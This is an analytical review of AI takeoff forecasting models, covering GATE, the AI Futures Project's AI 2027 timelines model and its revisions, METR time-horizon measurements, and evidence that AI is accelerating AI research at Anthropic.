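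A rough calculation shows how much this certainty matters. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Suppose AI could take over all their work in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a planner who was sure of this would pay up to about $31 trillion today to make it happen a year sooner. An investor who gave it a 50 per cent chance and expected to keep a tenth of the gains would pay about $1.5 trillion, which is close to the yearly average in the Brookings projection. Ordinary doubts about whether full automation will come and who will profit could therefore explain most of the gap between GATE and actual investment.

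Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons, including future regulation, taxes and the cost of robots, but say they can't identify the main one. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm AI might do. But they also acknowledge that investors may see errors in the model. Such errors seem the likelier explanation, given how far the default results are from observed investment.

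The assumption of foresight does make a model easier to test early. Most takeoff models make their distinctive predictions about events years away, but a model with forward-looking investors also predicts what those investors should be doing now. GATE's investment forecast failed within a year, which gave researchers something to investigate. Epoch would like a later version to include markets, wages and interest rates, partly because prices reflect expectations and would allow more of these early tests.

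### Scenarios or forecasts

In its user guide, Epoch describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and says the model is best for studying the general pattern of automation. The 23 per cent figure is therefore not a failed forecast in the way that a central bank's inflation forecast can be. But a conditional forecast is useful only if its conditions could hold, and there is no world government planning investment with perfect knowledge of how AI will develop.

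Some of the lessons depend on this assumption more than others. The table of ceilings does not involve the planner. It shows that even when tasks are poor substitutes, automating a third or a half of them can raise output a great deal, provided that AI labour is cheap and plentiful. This is a fair reply to economists who think that bottlenecks rule out rapid growth until automation is nearly complete. The claim that the world invests too little is much less secure, because it relies on the size of the planner's spending, which is the kind of number Epoch warns users not to take literally.

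GATE's omissions make its timing unreliable in both directions. It holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI never invents a better engine or drug, which makes growth too slow. It also lets software replace manual workers without anyone building robots, which makes growth too fast.

Benzell and Fradkin still valued the model as a bridge between technologists and economists, because its assumptions are explicit and each group can dispute them. Benzell most wanted the model to let users set the saving rate. A user could then enter a figure such as the 1 per cent of world output that the projected buildout represents, and see how quickly automation follows. But investment would no longer respond to expectations, so the user would again have to guess how a new tax or regulation would change it.

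## The AI Futures Model and its revisions, 2025 to 2026

Macroeconomic forecasters re-estimated their models often and adjusted the results by hand. The takeoff model with the most similar history belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group published its first model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. It replaced the model in December 2025 and revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The forecasts moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back to 2027.

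### The curve behind AI 2027

In the scenario, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The model forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended the trend in METR's time horizon measurements until the horizon was as long as the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

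In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027, the date in the scenario's title, was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in 2024. The date did not come from this calculation. Moving it later would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the timelines model mainly served to explain the group's reasoning.

The model's most important assumption was how the time horizon would grow. Lifland gave a weight of 45 per cent to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45 per cent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and 10 per cent to slower growth. He thought superexponential growth was probably right, but he gave it the same weight as exponential growth because he wasn't sure the data supported it and knew that many people disagreed.

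Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. (The model counts effective compute instead of months, but the arithmetic is the same if effective compute grows steadily.) If d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

5 × (1 + d + d² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − d) months

With d = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. With d = 0.98, it takes 250 months, or nearly 21 years, and with d = 1 it never happens. Yet after five doublings, the curves for d = 0.9 and d = 0.98 are only about three and a half months apart. The two are hard to distinguish with a few years of noisy measurements, so the forecaster has to choose d mostly on other grounds.

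In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal attacked the model on several points. Titotal argued that many different curves fit the past data and give very different forecasts. The date at which the superexponential curve becomes infinite also depends only on d and the first doubling time, so starting from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would give the same date as starting from 15 minutes.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) agreed that many curves fit. On the point about nanoseconds, it replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is fair, but it requires knowing how long doublings take at levels of capability that no AI has reached.

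The group also defended superexponential growth in time horizons. If the horizon measures which human tasks AI can do, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. The horizon can only become infinite with finite effective compute if its growth at some point becomes faster than exponential. This argument is persuasive about the eventual shape of the curve, but it barely helps in choosing between 0.9 and 0.98.

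Another of titotal's objections exposed a bug. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which rose from 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 at the superhuman coder milestone. The code set the multiplier at the halfway point to the geometric mean of those two numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the speed-up above 1, which would have given about 1.9 (the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1). When extended to earlier years, the faulty rule gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down.

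Correcting the bug made the median about nine months later. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted other corrections, and the group added a few of its own. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The group paid each critic $500 and said that such corrections were normal in a young field. They probably are, but readers of the original forecast could not have known it contained an error of this size.

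### Coding, then research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the replacement, divides takeoff into three stages. In the first, AI gradually takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extrapolates the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires. It then simulates the growth of effective compute from projections of hardware and staff, including the help researchers get from partly automated coding.

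In the next stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company still has limited computation to run them on. Better taste therefore helps by making each experiment more valuable. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete. In the last stage, AI improves itself without them until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

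The model therefore has its own version of the software feedback, which depends on how fast taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. With the median parameters, improvements in taste alone do not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last, but in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster.

The group said that only some parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. For d, Lifland first wrote down how hard he thought various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied. He then chose a median of 0.92, giving some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. He told AXRP that he was unsure about using the fit at all, because his reasons for expecting superexponential growth did not come from past data.

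With Lifland's median parameters, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The group broke down this delay of about five years as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Partly automated research speeds up progress less | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software progress needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
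| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of a year of the five-year change in the forecast came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from its builders' improvements to the model. For example, the old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. This left out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

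### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the new model was too complicated and too sensitive to the time horizon. He said that changing d alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had tried a milder version of this test, assuming exponential growth and keeping his other parameters unchanged, and his date moved five years later, to 2034.

Kwa's alternative, published by METR in February 2026, took about 15 hours to build and does not use the time horizon. It has two equations:

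dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computation, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The top line is a form of Jones's equation, in which 1 ÷ (1 − f) is the gain from people concentrating on the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. The bottom line is an S-shaped curve that turns effective compute, C × S, into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how steep the curve is.

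With α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, both in line with Kwa's ranges, automating half the tasks speeds up software research by only about 15 per cent. Kwa also assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year up to 2029, which nearly doubles the speed of research every year. Much of the progress in this model would therefore happen even if automation gave researchers little help.

The arithmetic behind Kwa's date can be done by hand. He assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026. Going from three-eighths to 99 per cent raises the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks 165-fold, which requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 165^(1/v). Kwa allowed 1/v to range from 1.5 to 4.2, and the midpoint gives roughly a two-million-fold increase. If software improves 5-fold a year and computation grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches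 that level in about 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later, partly because he expects growth in computation to slow after 2029.

The same calculation gives the start of 2029 for the lowest value of 1/v and the spring of 2034 for the highest. When Kwa let growth slow, values above 3.6 moved the date to 2036 or later. So his model also has a parameter that can change the date by many years, but 1/v is easier to study than d. Researchers could estimate 1/v by repeatedly measuring how much of their work AI takes over, whereas d describes time horizons far longer than any METR has measured.

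Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. His model is not an independent check, though, because he took its parameters from other timelines models and from asking around. He wanted to backtest it on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible. Automation, the main thing the model describes, was minimal before 2025. A macroeconomist in 1972 could at least compare a new model with a naive benchmark over past business cycles.

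### From time horizon to coding uplift

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and recent AI systems had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5 months.

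Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. But Lifland's date moved at least as far, and the update mentions no such change for him, so the new data must have accounted for much of the shift.

The time horizon was becoming hard to use as the model's anchor, which is the observed trend it uses to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's set of tasks was nearly saturated. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was also unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder required. Kokotajlo had asked in December whether a horizon of one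 month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. At four months per doubling, the horizon would take more than three years to grow from one month to 100 years.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made coding uplift their main anchor in August. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

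Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The full model's median uplift for the Automated Coder is 32, and using that as the threshold delays the forecast date by less than four months. The new anchor's main advantage is that disagreement about the threshold matters much less than it did for time horizons.

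The weakness is in measuring today's uplift. The value of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study. METR thought the study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Changing only the uplift between these two values moves the date between 2027 and 2030.

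The doubling time is also based mainly on surveys at Anthropic, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. This implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend. Part of the apparent growth could also come from the change of sample or of average, since the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months is longer partly because he deferred to other researchers' impressions.

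Revenue became the third anchor. The AI Futures Project fitted a curve on which the leading AI company's annual revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the group expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

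### Three anchors in one model

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the group. Kokotajlo saw this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied.

How much confidence the extra methods add depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each method has a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three methods has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 1.9 years, so the two extra methods barely reduce the error.

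The three dates are likely to be highly correlated because the anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The same equations and the same projections of computation and staff produce all three dates. The anchors also largely reflect the same development, the rapid improvement of coding agents in 2025 and 2026. Agents that can handle longer tasks save engineers more time and bring in more money, so if their progress stalled, all three trends would probably slow together.

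The same few people also chose the parameters for every method, and they already had a rough idea of when they expected the Automated Coder to arrive. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming those views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

The agreement between the anchors makes a large error in any one threshold less likely, because each anchor has its own. A bad guess about the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, for example, does not affect the uplift calculation. But the agreement does not protect against an error in the equations the anchors share.

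### Adjustments, and a grade for the scenario

Like the macroeconomists with their add factors, the forecasters adjust the model's output for what they think the equations omit. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He adjusted the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence in the other direction, raising the probability of less than three years from 43 to 60 per cent, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

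In August 2026, Brendan Halstead reduced the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent because he thought the model was too confident. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo's forecasts differ from Lifland's, Lifland replied that, apart from the explicit parameters, the biggest difference was probably "pure vibes-level", according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo simply feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder sooner.

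The group publishes the model's output next to the adjusted forecast, so outsiders can eventually check whether the judgement helped. Lifland thought it had. In April 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. At the end of the year he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment came from comparing events with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* how fast each predicted quantity was moving relative to the scenario. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

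That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent, while counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which was drawn incorrectly.

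By August the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The group had newer data but had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two estimates cover different sets of predictions. The scenario's Automated Coder arrives about 21 months after publication. It would arrive around the end of September 2027 at 70 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in March 2027 at 90 per cent. Stretching a scenario like this is a crude way to forecast, but it gave an earlier date than the simple uplift model, and in November the group's own forecasts moved in that direction.

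### Learning or refitting

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) responded to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. They calculated that the estimate implied AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

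Lifland's published medians show how far one forecaster's timeline has shifted. They are for slightly different milestones, and the last milestone comes later in takeoff than the others, so his final shift is larger than it looks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 | New model |
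| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | METR's report |

A forecaster who responds promptly to news should revise often, and not always in the same direction, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. Moves of two or three years are also small compared with the range Lifland gave in December 2025, when his 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was 2085. The April and November revisions followed new evidence about AI, as revisions should. The December revision mostly corrected mistakes in the model, which is also useful, but it means that the earlier probabilities had not allowed enough for model error.

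The November result is the more serious problem. The group had just updated its parameters, added two anchors and become slightly more confident, yet one of the model's first important predictions to be tested against new evidence did badly. In December, the change that delayed the forecast most was a lower estimate of how much partly automated research helps. By November, it seemed to help more than the new model assumed. The faulty model of April 2025 had assumed a larger effect, but correcting the bug was still right. A faulty model can come closer to the outcome, just as a naive forecast can beat a structural equation without describing the economy better.

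The group responded by keeping the existing model and selecting only the simulations that matched the new estimate. Among these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Selecting simulations this way is correct if the equations are sound and the true parameter values lie in an unlikely part of their ranges. But when an outcome the model gave a probability below 4 per cent occurs, that is also a reason to doubt the equations, which all the selected simulations share. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

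Selecting simulations in this way resembles using an add factor, because it brings the model back into line with the latest observation without explaining why the model was wrong. That may be good enough for forecasting the next few months, but it is less useful for judging a policy such as a limit on computation, whose effect depends on whether the extra speed came from better coding, better research taste or more experiments.

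Besides the selected simulations, the group uses simpler extrapolations of research taste, staff surveys and Anthropic's figures on automation, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations use fewer of the model's equations, though most draw on the recent experience of one company, Anthropic.

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make it more certain about when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group replied that it should on average, or else they were doing something wrong, but that uncertainty could grow if the date appeared to be moving further away. Outsiders could check this by keeping each published version of the model fixed and scoring its predictions of quantities such as coding uplift a few months ahead. If later versions predict the next few months better than earlier ones, the group is learning rather than only refitting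 the model to past data. The latest forecast has a median of February 2027, so a miss then would be weak evidence against it. But if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, that will count against every forecaster in the group.

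## The acceleration of AI progress since 2024

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026 because AI progress had sped up more than in almost any of its simulations. This was the second apparent speed-up in three years. The first came in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second appeared at Anthropic in late 2025.

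A speed-up in AI progress can look like a structural break whether it comes from automated research or from a new training method. A takeoff model predicts some acceleration because it includes a feedback term, in which automation speeds up research. A new training method comes from outside the model, so a speed-up that it causes is no evidence for the feedback and may not last.

### How METR measures a time horizon

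In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It estimated how each model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and found the task length at which the rate reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 10 per cent of those that take 4 hours. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so an S-shaped curve through both points crosses 50 per cent after two doublings, at 1 hour. This is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and its 80 per cent horizon is 25 minutes. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish much sooner. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes is the time a skilled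 person would need.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on that update, gives a doubling time of about 4 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about 3 months for those released in 2025 alone. It uses 3.5 months as a summary figure, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

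The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Systematic errors as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

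### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks take people 8 hours and a new model completes 7 out of 10 of them. On the curve from the earlier example, its horizon is about 14 hours. With 6 successes it would be 10 hours, and with 8 it would be 19. Two more successes therefore raise the estimate as much as three months of progress at the recent rate would. If the model completed all ten, the results would put no upper limit on its horizon.

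METR came close to this point in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half her forecast, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact.

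*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time METR has the results, the next model may be able to do most of the tasks.

METR extended its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical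 arguments. An acceleration in coding is therefore weaker evidence about research as a whole than the time horizon trend alone suggests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure avoids human timings by combining existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

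Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent and equals 50 per cent when capability matches difficulty. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. If model A scores 73 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second, the second is 1 unit harder. If model B scores 73 per cent on the second, it is 1 unit more capable than A, even if nobody tested it on the first. With enough such overlaps, Ho and colleagues could place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

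They then fitted two straight lines to the scores of the best models, estimating from the data where the lines met. The break came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The growth of METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor at about the same time.

Ho and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration it reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that progress has doubled in speed should therefore raise that to only about 40 per cent after a positive result, even if the test never misses a real doubling. Economists' tests of the Lucas critique had the opposite fault of usually missing real breaks.

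A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested whether allowing for an acceleration would have improved forecasts. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series, used them to predict the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth index, built from unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

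This is good evidence for a break in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. It does little to establish the shape of the trend after that, because several curves that keep accelerating also forecast well.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that none of these scales has equal units. Nobody knows whether a gain of 10 points at the top of the index is as large an improvement as 10 points at the bottom, so progress that is steady on one scale may accelerate on another. The objection applies less to a sudden break, because a slope that doubles on one date also doubles on that date on any smoothly stretched version of the scale. But stretching can create or remove gradual acceleration, which is what the feedback term in a takeoff model predicts.

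### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for the second speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

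The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which METR could also apply to unreleased models. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
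| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range and the same figure for all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent growth look too fast, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

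Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, could explain the data from public models alone, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that the new slope was 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one. A one-off jump could therefore account for part of the 1.9.

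METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers progress faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material, both of which a takeoff model needs.

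### Feedback, or a new method arriving late

The first speed-up almost certainly came from outside the feedback loop in takeoff models, in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2024 companies began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI model for reaching correct answers, and to let AI models compute for longer on each problem. AI agents at the time were too weak to have doubled the speed of research.

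The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the second speed-up may be a repeat of the first at another company. The 2024 break in the overall trend came from OpenAI's models, which led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when the slope of their trend suddenly doubled, as OpenAI's had. If AI feedback had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate of improvement seems to have doubled once.

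Some of METR's findings fit this account. METR thought that non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when the break began. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher in the report favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. But Anthropic had released reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, months before its break. This account therefore holds only if Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning long before using it on a large scale, and the public data can't show whether it did.

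Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80 per cent figure in another way. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but companies also use computation to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more of it. One equation he uses is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

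If labour and research compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the extra progress. If METR's 80 per cent includes both, AI labour alone explains about 44 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that the share is below 50 per cent.

Models differ on whether the extra compute counts as feedback. In GATE, better AI attracts more investment, so the loop includes chips that a company buys because AI has made its researchers more productive. In the software feedback equation, compute is fixed and only the labour share counts. These two approaches imply different futures because a company can copy AI researchers faster than it can build data centres.

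The distinction also affects the argument in *Updates from METR report*, where Davidson (2026) reassessed his views. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He had underestimated the first link most. On the second, he argues that labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute bottleneck, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. This argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because research compute would have risen along with labour. Davidson thinks that compute bottlenecks could still appear later, and that whether progress accelerates after full automation "could go either way".

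### Did the takeoff models predict it?

The biological anchors model and Davidson's 2023 model could not have predicted the date of the 2024 break, because they have no term for the invention of a training method. They treat algorithmic progress as an average rate, and a new method shifts the average. Missing the break caused only a small forecasting error in the short run. When Ho and colleagues extended the ECI trend from September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst moment, the trend only slightly underestimated the following year's AI models.

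The second speed-up is a fairer test because it may involve feedback. Takeoff models predicted its direction but were less accurate about its size and date. The AI Futures Model gave a very low probability to such a large AI contribution by then, and the older AI 2027 scenario came closer.

Kwa's smaller model is even harder to reconcile with METR's attribution. If training compute grew no faster than before, AI must have roughly doubled the pace of software progress to account for METR's figures. With the exponent of 0.2 on labour used earlier, automation alone can double the pace only if 1 ÷ (1 − f) is 32, meaning AI can do 97 per cent of research tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. So either labour matters more than that exponent implies, or research compute and new methods explain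 more of the speed-up than METR thought.

Forecasters who relied on unaided judgement did no better than the equations. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who tends to forecast faster progress than most, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Will it last?

The argument for a return to the slower trend is that compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing as fast as it has. Suppose a company's total training compute grows 4-fold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1 per cent to 4, 16 and then 64 per cent in successive years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 16-fold a year. After that, the share can't even double, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total. On this reasoning, *METR Time Horizons* predicted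 early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next. A reader commented on the post that the 80 per cent time horizon seemed to have already returned to its older slope after OpenAI's o3 model of 2025.

The slowdown had not appeared in METR's 50 per cent horizons or in Anthropic's index by November. That counts against the prediction for 2026 but does not rule out a slowdown in 2027. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training may now be too high to double again.

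The case for further acceleration is that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding, which the observed factor of 1.9 can't justify by itself because it fits both a lasting doubling and a compounding acceleration.

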